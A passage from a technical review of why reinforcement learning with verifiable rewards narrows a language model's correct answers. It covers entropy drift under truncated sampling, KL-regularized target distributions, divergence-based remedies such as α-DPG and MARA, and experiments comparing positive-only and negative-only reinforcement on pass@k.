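Wang and colleagues call a sampler sharper than the model if it never multiplies a less likely token's probability by a larger factor than a more likely token's. Top-p sampling and temperatures below 1 are sharper. According to the theorem, a positive constant lowers entropy on average under a sharper sampler, and a negative one raises it. The directions reverse under a flatter sampler, such as one with a temperature above 1. The proof covers small, plain gradient steps and treats the logits at each position as independent, so the size of the effect in a real network has to be measured experimentally.

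Wang and colleagues tested this by varying how training treated responses with no checkable answer, most of which had hit the length limit. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B on mathematics problems, using advantages that summed to zero across each group of responses. Their loss weighted every token equally, so long responses counted for more. The average advantage per token was about −0.08 when they treated the responses without checkable answers as failures, and about +0.30 when they left them out of the loss but still counted them in the baseline.

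With truncated sampling, entropy rose in the first case and fell in the second, and the rates of change differed by 0.021 per training step. With exact sampling, only 3% of that difference remained. At a temperature of 1.2 without truncation, entropy fell in the first case and rose in the second, as the theorem predicts. Shifting the advantages changed entropy in proportion to the shift under truncated sampling but not under exact sampling.

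Wang and colleagues didn't train on PSR or NSR alone, but their result matters for comparing the two. The average advantages of PSR and NSR differ by 1, compared with 0.38 between the two treatments in their experiment. The effect levelled off at large shifts, so it wouldn't necessarily grow in proportion to this difference. Still, truncated sampling could make NSR look better at maintaining entropy for a reason unrelated to which answers are correct.

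Higher entropy isn't always good either. In a longer run that counted unfinished responses as failures, entropy had passed 0.5 by step 17, and accuracy on held-out problems fell from 46% to zero by step 50. Nearly all of the drift disappeared when the model's probabilities were rescaled over the tokens that the sampler kept. Correcting each token with a probability ratio left 98% of it, and making four clipped updates per batch amplified it sevenfold. Wang and colleagues also surveyed projects, and 7 of the 55 that disclosed their sampling settings trained with an uncorrected mismatch.

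### Concentration with exact gradients

Even with perfect sampling, a model can lose some of its correct solutions. A verifier usually gives every correct solution the same reward, so *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out that higher accuracy doesn't determine how a model should divide probability among them. But the ordinary softmax gradient favours the correct solutions that are already likely.

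Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio between two outcomes changes under exact gradients:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the average reward. The probabilities appear on the right because the model draws likely outcomes more often and so updates them more often. For two correct answers, both advantages equal the error rate $1-P$, and the formula becomes

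$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(p_i-p_j)(1-P)$$

The more likely answer therefore gains on the other even though both get the same reward. This gain is the average change of 0.03 in the earlier example, where the probabilities differed by 0.3 and the error rate was 0.1. It comes from the exact gradient, so it is the same for PSR and NSR.

For correct answers, the log-ratio can't keep growing linearly, because that would need a constant push, and the push is proportional to the error rate, which falls as training succeeds. With the ordinary gradient, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, so the log-ratio grows only as fast as $\log t$ and the ratio grows as a power of $t$. Sinha and colleagues are therefore wrong that the ratio grows exponentially for correct answers, a claim they derive from linear growth in the log-ratio and use to argue that collapse is inevitable.

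A small example shows how large the difference is. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and one wrong answer starts at 0.5. The table is computed from the exact gradient, and one unit of time equals a step of size 1.

| Error rate | Time (approximate) | Ratio of the two correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 65 | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 560 | 12.8 |

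The ratio roughly doubles between times 9 and 65 but reaches only about 13 by time 560. Exponential growth at the earlier rate would have put it in the thousands. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the ratio grow faster, but still not exponentially. *Rate or Fate?* finds that with this division the error rate falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, while the push between correct answers shrinks with the square root of the error rate, so the ratio still grows as a power of $t$.

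Sinha and colleagues are right about the eventual outcome in this idealized setting. *Rate or Fate?* also finds that all correct answers except the initially most likely one (or any tied with it) eventually vanish. *Small steps no more* notes that with exact gradients, almost no starting point leads to a lasting mixture of equally good options. But even at an error rate of 0.1%, the less likely answer in the example still has a probability of about 7%, so a few dozen samples would usually include it.

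This seems to contradict Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's finding that GRPO preserves the ratio between correct answers on average. The results differ because Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the natural gradient, which removes the probabilities from the right-hand side of Sinha and colleagues' formula. The log-ratio between two answers then changes with the difference in their rewards, which is zero when both are correct. In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues also describe the change as depending on the reward difference, but their theorem for the ordinary gradient doesn't support that.

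Sinha and colleagues also state that their formula holds with entropy bonuses and penalties for drifting from a reference model, but this is true only if those terms don't contribute to the gradient. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations show that an entropy bonus that does contribute pulls the log-ratio back towards zero, so collapse isn't inevitable once the objective includes one.

A weak entropy bonus may not be enough, though. Sinha and colleagues trained a policy on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. With GRPO and an entropy bonus, the policy found both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time. Dividing each reward by how often it reached that destination kept the policy going to both.

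### The update equation

Turner and Einhorn's forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* attributes mode collapse to how the advantage is computed. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The baseline is a running estimate of the expected reward. Whenever the model writes "party", the estimate drops, so the next "wedding" earns more than the estimate and its probability rises again. This can repeat until "wedding" has almost all the probability.

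One proposal is to compare the reward with a prediction for the particular word the model chose. The updates stop once the prediction is accurate, so the probability of "wedding", starting from an even split, settles at about 62% rather than approaching 100%.

One commenter objected that the estimate oscillates because of its learning rate, not because of a flaw in the advantage itself. The objection to the example is fair, but an accurate estimate wouldn't prevent the collapse. As long as the model sometimes writes "party", the average reward is below 1 and "wedding" has a positive advantage. Putting all the probability on "wedding" maximizes the expected reward. This argument depends on unequal rewards, so it doesn't explain why a model would favour one of two equally correct answers.

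In the simple case that Turner and Einhorn analyze, their variant would preserve the ratio between correct answers, because each one's logit would rise by the same total amount. But it would also leave some probability on wrong answers. With rewards of 1 and 0, a model that started at 50% accuracy would stop at 73%. Another commenter raised this problem with the example of a choice between saving a life and committing murder, where one would want the model to collapse onto the better option.

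Einhorn tested the variant on a very small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. PPO quickly settled on the best fixed pattern. The variant kept a mixture of moves, but its results differed between runs, and it seemed to drift towards choosing at random. Turner later came to think reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than was assumed in the original argument.

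## The distribution training aims at, and why it reaches only part of it

Gradients describe how training changes a model, but not which output distribution it should end up with. When a problem has several correct answers, a model can be 100% accurate whether it always gives the same one or uses them all. Two groups of researchers have worked out which of these distributions reinforcement learning aims at. They use the same mathematics but attribute the loss of diversity in the model's answers to different parts of it.

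### The filtered model

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five possible responses. The base model assigns them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. Deleting the two wrong responses and rescaling the rest gives 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. This is the filtered model, the base model conditioned on being correct:

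$$\pi_*(y)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(y)/P_0 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $P_0$ is its accuracy, 0.5 in the example. The second response is 2.2 times as likely as the first both before and after filtering.

The filtered model is a natural target because it changes the base model as little as perfect accuracy allows. The usual measure of change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

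$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes its value. Now let $q$ be any distribution that gives only correct answers. For every answer it can give, $\pi_0(y)=P_0\,\pi_*(y)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_*)+\log\frac{1}{P_0}$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the term before it is zero only when $q$ is the filtered model. The filtered model is therefore closer to the base model than any other distribution that is always correct. In the example, its divergence is 0.69, compared with 1.51 for always giving the second response and 2.30 for always giving the first.

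Filtering multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $1/P_0$. A model that matched the filtered model would solve, on the first try, every problem the base model could ever solve. A trained model that falls below its base model at large $k$ has therefore missed this target.

### What expected reward leaves open

With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is the accuracy. It equals 1 for the filtered model, for a model that always gives the first response, and for any other mixture of correct responses. Dymetman calls the objective degenerate because it has infinitely many best solutions and gives no basis for choosing among them.

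Expected reward is the same however a model spreads probability among correct answers, so concentrating on a few of them earns no more reward. The pressure to collapse must therefore come from how training increases reward. Sinha and colleagues instead attribute this pressure to the expected-reward objective itself, and regard a KL penalty as only opposing it.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* measures the size of this effect with ModeBench, a set of problems that each have many solutions. The ModeBench verifier checks whether a response is correct and identifies which solution it contains. The paper measures diversity as the chance that two correct responses to the same problem contain different solutions. Training lowered this chance for the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training algorithms and five kinds of problem.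 On the Python problems, the base model solved 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way, while one trained version did so for only 22.

Fully trained commercial models can be even narrower. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but they included an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. This result doesn't show which stage of training was responsible.

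### The target behind a KL penalty

A penalty for moving away from the base model breaks the tie. The penalized objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved that maximizing this objective amounts to matching a particular distribution. That distribution is the base model tilted towards high reward:

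$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r=\beta(\log\pi_\beta-\log\pi_0+\log Z)$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the base model and leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best policy minimizes the divergence from the tilted distribution. If the model can represent any distribution, that policy is the tilted distribution.

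With rewards of 1 and 0, tilting multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales. The table shows the result for the five responses.

| $\beta$ | First | Second | Third | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (base model) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.003 |
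| Approaching 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 |

As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model. At exactly zero, the penalty vanishes and the objective is again flat across correct answers, so chance and the path of training determine which of them the model favors.

Dymetman points out that $\beta$ is hard to interpret because the target accuracy it sets depends on the base model's accuracy. A 90% target requires a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same formula applies to each prompt separately, so one value of $\beta$ sets different target accuracies for easy and hard problems.

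The divergence in the last equation is the reverse KL, which puts the model first and the target second. It is large when the model puts probability where the target has almost none. The forward KL puts the target first and is large when the model gives almost no probability to something the target includes. A softmax always leaves some probability on wrong answers, and the filtered model gives them none, so the reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite for every language model, while the forward KL is finite.

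The tilted distribution avoids the infinity by keeping a little probability on wrong answers, but a weak penalty makes accuracy count for far more than variety. Dymetman compares two candidates for the five-response problem. The first is close to the filtered model, but 7% of its answers are wrong. The second has probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.01, so it is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the third response 88% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.05 higher than the first candidate's and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.78 higher, so it scores better when $\beta$ is below about 0.064. The filtered model would beat both at small $\beta$, but that helps only if training can reach it.

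### When the model can't represent the target

A language model writes one token at a time, and that process can't produce every distribution. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some base models and simple verifiers, no model of this kind can match the filtered model. Memorizing a single correct answer is much easier, because the model only has to learn one next token at each position.

Dymetman built an example small enough to compute exactly. Each response consists of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible responses. A response is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of them. The base model has random parameters and is correct about 35% of the time. The model being trained is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. It generates the third token without access to the first, so it can't reproduce the filtered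 model. Dymetman trained it on the penalized objective with exact gradients, which rules out sampling noise.

| $\beta$ | Entropy | Most likely responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many responses |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The entropy started near 3.1, while the filtered model's entropy is about 2.0. Dymetman also measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1. With a weak penalty, the trained model ended up about 0.67 from the filtered model, although a bigram model can get within about 0.37. The averages across eight different random base models were similar, at 0.70 and 0.36.

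Getting closer to the target makes the model less accurate. The trained model was almost always correct, while the bigram model with the lowest forward KL to the target was correct only 39% of the time. A model this limited can't fully cover the target and also avoid mistakes.

But the bigram restriction explains only part of the collapse. A bigram model that is always correct can use at most three of the nine correct responses, because each middle token must lead to one fixed last token and so allows only one first token. This explains why six responses were lost, but not why two more were. A bigram model can write 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions, which is just as accurate as always writing 000 and closer to the base model. That model has a higher objective at every positive $\beta$, yet gradient ascent ended up on 000 alone.

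Dymetman saw the same thing with a trigram model, which can represent the filtered model exactly. The trigram model still collapsed when training started from the base model with a weak penalty, because the steep early rise in accuracy brought it close to a single answer before the penalty had much effect. Starting from the solution for a moderate $\beta$ substantially reduced the collapse. So the result depends on the path training takes, even when the model can represent the target and the gradients are exact. This fits the tendency of the softmax gradient to favour whichever correct answer is already more likely.

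### Training on correct answers alone

The reverse-KL argument applies to reinforcement learning on the full reward, both positive and negative. It doesn't show that positive reinforcement in particular causes narrowing, since on-policy PSR and NSR have the same average gradient. Training only on correct answers can amount to minimizing forward KL.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning does this in its basic form, which imitates correct responses from a fixed base model. Those responses are samples from the filtered model. Imitating them means raising their average log-probability, and

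$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_*\,\|\,\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_*}[\log\pi(y)]-\mathcal{H}(\pi_*)$$

The filtered model's entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi_*)$ is constant, so the two goals are the same, as Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) show in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough model, positive-only training would produce the filtered model and keep every correct answer. In the five-response example, the first, second and third responses would make up 20%, 44% and 36% of the training data, and the model would learn those frequencies.

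Real training sets are much smaller. A solution with a probability of 1% has only a 7.7% chance of appearing at least once in eight draws, compared with 92% in 256 draws. If it doesn't appear, training tends to lower its probability. Kruszewski and colleagues also warn that a model can overfit to the fixed pool of samples.

Repeating the procedure makes the losses add up. Suppose the model fits eight correct samples exactly in each round, and the next round draws its samples from the fitted model. A solution missing from one round's samples can never come back. On average, the chance that two correct answers differ falls by an eighth per round, so it halves in about five rounds even though no solution is better than another. A neural network doesn't fit its samples this exactly, and it also learns from other prompts, so the real rate will differ.

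PSR samples from the current model without reweighting, so its updates follow the gradient of accuracy instead of forward KL. To minimize forward KL with these samples, training would have to multiply each response's update by $\pi_*(y)/\pi(y)$. Suppose the model has drifted to the lopsided candidate above, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.88 for the correct responses. The second response should then get a weight of $0.44/0.05=8.8$ and the third a weight of $0.36/0.88\approx0.41$, but PSR gives both a weight of 1.

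*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* adds a purely positive loss that gives correct solutions equal weight, however often the model produces them. The method stores one example of each distinct correct solution that the model finds for a training problem, then keeps training on the stored examples. Adding this loss to two reinforcement learning algorithms improved pass@8 and the diversity of correct answers for models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. The method needs a verifier that can tell solutions apart, which is easy for graph colourings and hard for ordinary mathematical proofs.

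Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use a similar rehearsal without needing to tell solutions apart. Before training, they sample from the base model, pick out the prompts it almost always solves and keep its correct answers. On those prompts, they train with the forward KL or the more symmetric Jensen-Shannon divergence as the loss. On all other prompts, they use ordinary clipped reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. With Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and database queries, the method beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k. Models trained with a reverse-KL penalty, or with none, still solved only about 85% of the problems they had been able to solve before training.

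The benefit that Li and colleagues attribute to their choice of divergence may come as much from extra training on old answers as from the direction of the KL. With samples from a fixed base model, their forward-KL loss is the same as imitating correct answers, and they apply it to different prompts from the reinforcement learning loss.

### Aiming at the filtered model with other divergences

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered model as the target and change how training measures the distance to it. They use the $\alpha$-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at $\alpha=0$ to reverse KL at $\alpha=1$. Their method, $\alpha$-DPG, samples from the current model and replaces the verifier's reward with

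$$\hat R(y)=\min\!\left\{\left(\frac{\pi_*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1,\;M\right\}$$

The cap $M$, set to 10, stops very rare answers from producing huge updates. The method then subtracts a baseline, the average for the other responses to the same prompt, and makes an ordinary policy-gradient update. Computing $\pi_*$ requires the base model's accuracy on each prompt, which the method estimates from the sampled responses.

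For the lopsided model, the ratio raised to the power $1-\alpha$ comes out as follows.

| Response | Current probability | Target | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.25$ | $\alpha=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.44 | 8.8 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.01 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $\alpha$ close to 1, every correct response gets the same reward, as in plain REINFORCE. With a small $\alpha$, correct responses that the model rarely produces get a much larger reward than common ones. At $\alpha=0$ the average weight is 1, so the third response has a negative advantage and loses probability despite being correct. Neither PSR nor NSR penalizes a correct response, because both depend only on the verifier's verdict.

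Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter prover, on about 10,000 solvable problems for 200 steps. They then drew 256 proofs for each of 200 held-out problems. The main GRPO run had no KL penalty and didn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
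|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty ($\beta=0.1$) | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| $\alpha$-DPG, $\alpha=0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| $\alpha$-DPG, $\alpha=0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| $\alpha$-DPG, $\alpha=0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO started well ahead of the base model, but the base model had overtaken it by pass@16. $\alpha$-DPG with $\alpha = 0.25$ had the best pass@256 of all the methods tested, and raising $\alpha$ improved accuracy but reduced coverage. Of the 200 test problems, GRPO solved 11 fewer than the base model at 256 samples, and $\alpha$-DPG at 0.25 solved four more than the base model.

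Losing alternative proofs lowers pass@256 only when the narrowing carries over to theorems where the favoured approach fails. GRPO turned many medium and hard problems into easy ones, but the trained model found no correct proof for some others that the base model could solve. On one test problem, it wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable, and the variety of proof steps stayed close to the base model's.

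The strong-penalty run weakens the case against reverse KL, because it uses reverse KL and still matches the base model's coverage. In theory, its target is almost the filtered model. A $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which would bring accuracy above 99% on any problem the base model solves 1% of the time. The run's accuracy on held-out problems was 61%, so it finished far from that target and probably kept its coverage by staying close to the base model. $\alpha$-DPG at 0.25 had a modest advantage over this run on one base model and one task, with accuracy 1.3 points higher and three more problems solved.

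Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame reverse KL in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. Their method, DMPO, pushes the model's relative preferences among the responses in each sampled group towards a target based on their rewards. It compares only those responses, so it can't directly protect a solution that is missing from the group. DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality on a set of hard optimization problems, against GRPO's 40.1%, but that score doesn't measure how many different solutions the model finds.

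### Choosing a different target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when a trained model's outputs lack variety, it is because the target distribution lacks it too. A sufficiently flexible model can match the whole target with either direction of KL. Reverse KL's reputation for picking out one peak of a distribution and ignoring the others comes from fitting restrictive models, such as a single bell curve.

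The formula for the tilted distribution supports them in two ways. First, when two answers have the same reward, their ratio in the target is the same as in the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$, so if the base model gives one of them 1,000 times as often as the other, the target does too. Second, when rewards differ, a weak penalty turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. With a typical $\beta$ of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the base model.

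Switching to a forward-KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, changes the formula for the target but preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the combined objective doesn't, in general, have the same gradient as a forward KL to any fixed target. Adding a forward-KL penalty to the reward therefore differs from minimizing the forward KL to the filtered model, which is what rejection sampling does. They also note that GRPO's usual penalty may have been estimating forward KL by accident, which makes it harder to attribute GRPO's results to reverse KL.

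Their remedy, called MARA, changes the rewards so that all good answers have equal probability in the target. In each batch, it takes the good answer $z$ that is most likely under the base model and gives every good answer $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

In the five-response example with $\beta=0.1$, the second response is the reference and keeps its reward of 1. The first response's reward rises to about 1.08 and the third's to about 1.02. These increases exactly cancel the differences in the base model's probabilities for the three correct responses, so each has a probability of almost one third in the target distribution.

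GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one run ended up writing only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs wrote both about equally often and still learned the required format. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred, but some settled on 2. The target distribution keeps the base model's preference for 1, so it can't explain the collapses onto 2. Sampling noise or the path of training must have caused some of the collapse.

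The results on larger tasks are more mixed. A 1.7-billion-parameter chat model trained with the better version of MARA scored 1.60 on a reward model that it hadn't trained against, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, and gave more distinct kinds of answer. But its answers were no more diverse in meaning than GRPO's, by one measure, and less diverse than the base model's. In one drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but they covered fewer structurally distinct groups (59, compared with 67).

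One reason may be that MARA equalizes probability across exact outputs rather than across ideas. Its bonus depends on the probability of the whole text, so a correct answer gets a larger bonus for unusual wording, and often for greater length, as well as for an unusual approach. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found a similar gap between varied wording and varied approaches in other methods designed to preserve diversity. With Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, none of these methods produced significantly more distinct approaches than ordinary GRPO, and all produced fewer than the base model.

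### Where the two explanations conflict

With right-or-wrong rewards and a weak penalty, the target that GX-Chen and colleagues criticize is the same filtered model that Kruszewski and colleagues want to reach. They disagree about whether it is diverse enough. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep whatever variety the base model has, while GX-Chen and colleagues want good answers to be equally likely even if the base model makes one much more likely than the others. If the base model already solves a problem the same way 99.9% of the time, a better divergence can't help much, because the filtered model is just as concentrated on that solution. If the base model regularly uses several solutions and training leaves only one, the loss of variety doesn't come from the target.

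The cause of the observed collapse is disputed. Kruszewski and colleagues blame the divergence, not the target. The fall below the base model at large $k$ supports the view that the target is not at fault, since the filtered model makes every correct answer more likely than the base model does. Whether the divergence is at fault is less certain. Dymetman's trigram model collapsed even though it could represent the target, so the direction of the KL may matter mainly through its effect on the path training takes. To test this, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest starting training with a low $\alpha$ and raising it gradually, which they haven't yet tried. If the resulting model keeps more variety than one trained with a high $\alpha$ throughout, the path matters; if not, the limits of what the model can represent matter more.

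The two remedies can be combined, because one changes the target and the other changes how training approaches it. Replaying stored solutions with equal weight already does both. Apart from an adjustment for length, its loss is the forward KL to a target that gives every solution found so far equal probability.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers another explanation, that the decline at large $k$ comes from continued training on problems the model can already solve. It finds that, with the usual number of samples per prompt, most updates do not extend the range of problems the model can solve. On this account, the decline depends on how long training continues on solved problems as well as on the distribution that training aims at.

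## Experiments that separate the two signals

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions at large $k$ in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Later researchers trained models on one signal at a time to find out which of the two is responsible.

### How far trained models fall behind

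For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion) to versions that another group had trained with GRPO. They used the same prompts, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings for both versions. On every benchmark, the trained model had the higher pass@$k$ at small $k$, but the base model overtook it as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. As training went on, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, performed similarly.

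A base model given hundreds of tries might guess some of the answers, since a mathematics verifier checks only the final result. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but they give no sign that guessing explains the base model's lead. Guessing is hardly a concern in programming, where a guess rarely passes every unit test.

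Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' solutions already lay within the base model's output distribution. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

Later work supports a weaker version of this. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, with losses in some cases and limited gains in others. So a large drop isn't inevitable, but ordinary RLVR didn't expand coverage much either.

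Cai and colleagues did raise pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, using solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 tries, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. The teacher's solutions supplied information that the model's own samples lacked, so this gain doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who found that imitating a stronger model can expand coverage. Cai and colleagues also cite more optimistic studies, which either score the reasoning as well as the final answer or train for longer under careful control.

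*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* finds that when training reduces the variety of answers to solved problems, the loss spreads to unsolved problems too.

### Training on one signal at a time

In the central experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialized in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each batch contained 1,024 prompts with eight responses per prompt. The GRPO and PPO runs learned from all the responses in a batch, while the PSR and NSR runs each learned from only some of them. Zhu and colleagues then evaluated the models by drawing 256 responses to each problem in three test sets. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

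| | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

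NSR raised first-try accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points without reinforcing any correct answers, and its pass@256 was the same as the base model's. PSR gained 10.9 points on the first try, but its pass@$k$ was below the base model's from $k=4$ onwards. GRPO fell below the base model at $k=16$ and PPO at $k=32$. NSR did not fall below it on any of the three test sets, at any $k$ that Zhu and colleagues report.

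NSR ended up slightly more accurate than PSR on MATH, so greater accuracy doesn't explain PSR's loss of coverage. The result is also evidence against the idea that NSR keeps its coverage only because it trains the model less. That idea is plausible because NSR makes fewer updates as accuracy improves, and a barely changed model would keep nearly all of the base model's coverage.

Entropy followed the same order. On held-out problems, it stayed close to the base model's under NSR and fell quickly under PSR. GRPO and PPO came in between, although PPO's entropy recovered slightly late in training. The share of training prompts for which all eight responses were correct rose fastest under PSR. PSR's test accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, and the other methods overtook it.

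The comparison between PSR and NSR has fewer confounds than the one between NSR and GRPO. The PSR and NSR runs both used a fixed reward of +1 or −1 and no KL penalty, whereas GRPO and PPO used a small KL penalty and computed advantages relative to a baseline. These differences could be part of the reason NSR had better coverage than GRPO.

Even the cleaner comparison doesn't identify the mechanism. In theory the two signals have the same average update, but Zhu and colleagues made more than one update on each batch and clipped the probability ratios, and the loss they give divides by response length. Any of these departures from the theory could contribute, as could sampling noise, and they didn't vary the departures one at a time.

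A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer with or without long reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with long reasoning off, to see whether training could bring out an ability the model already had. On MATH, NSR reached 94.0% at pass@1 and 98.0% at pass@64, and GRPO reached 93.9% and 98.2%. The untrained model scored 94.5% and 97.8% with long reasoning on. PSR did not bring out this ability and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

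One plausible explanation is that PSR, which can only reinforce responses the model produces, strengthened the short style that dominated the samples. However, this experiment measures how well training brings out a strong ability from earlier training, so it provides weaker evidence about models without such an ability.

The NeurIPS version of the paper added Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Zhu and colleagues report the same overall pattern across the three models: NSR improves on the base model throughout the range of $k$, while PSR improves pass@1 but hurts pass@k at larger $k$.

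### How much the benchmarks can show

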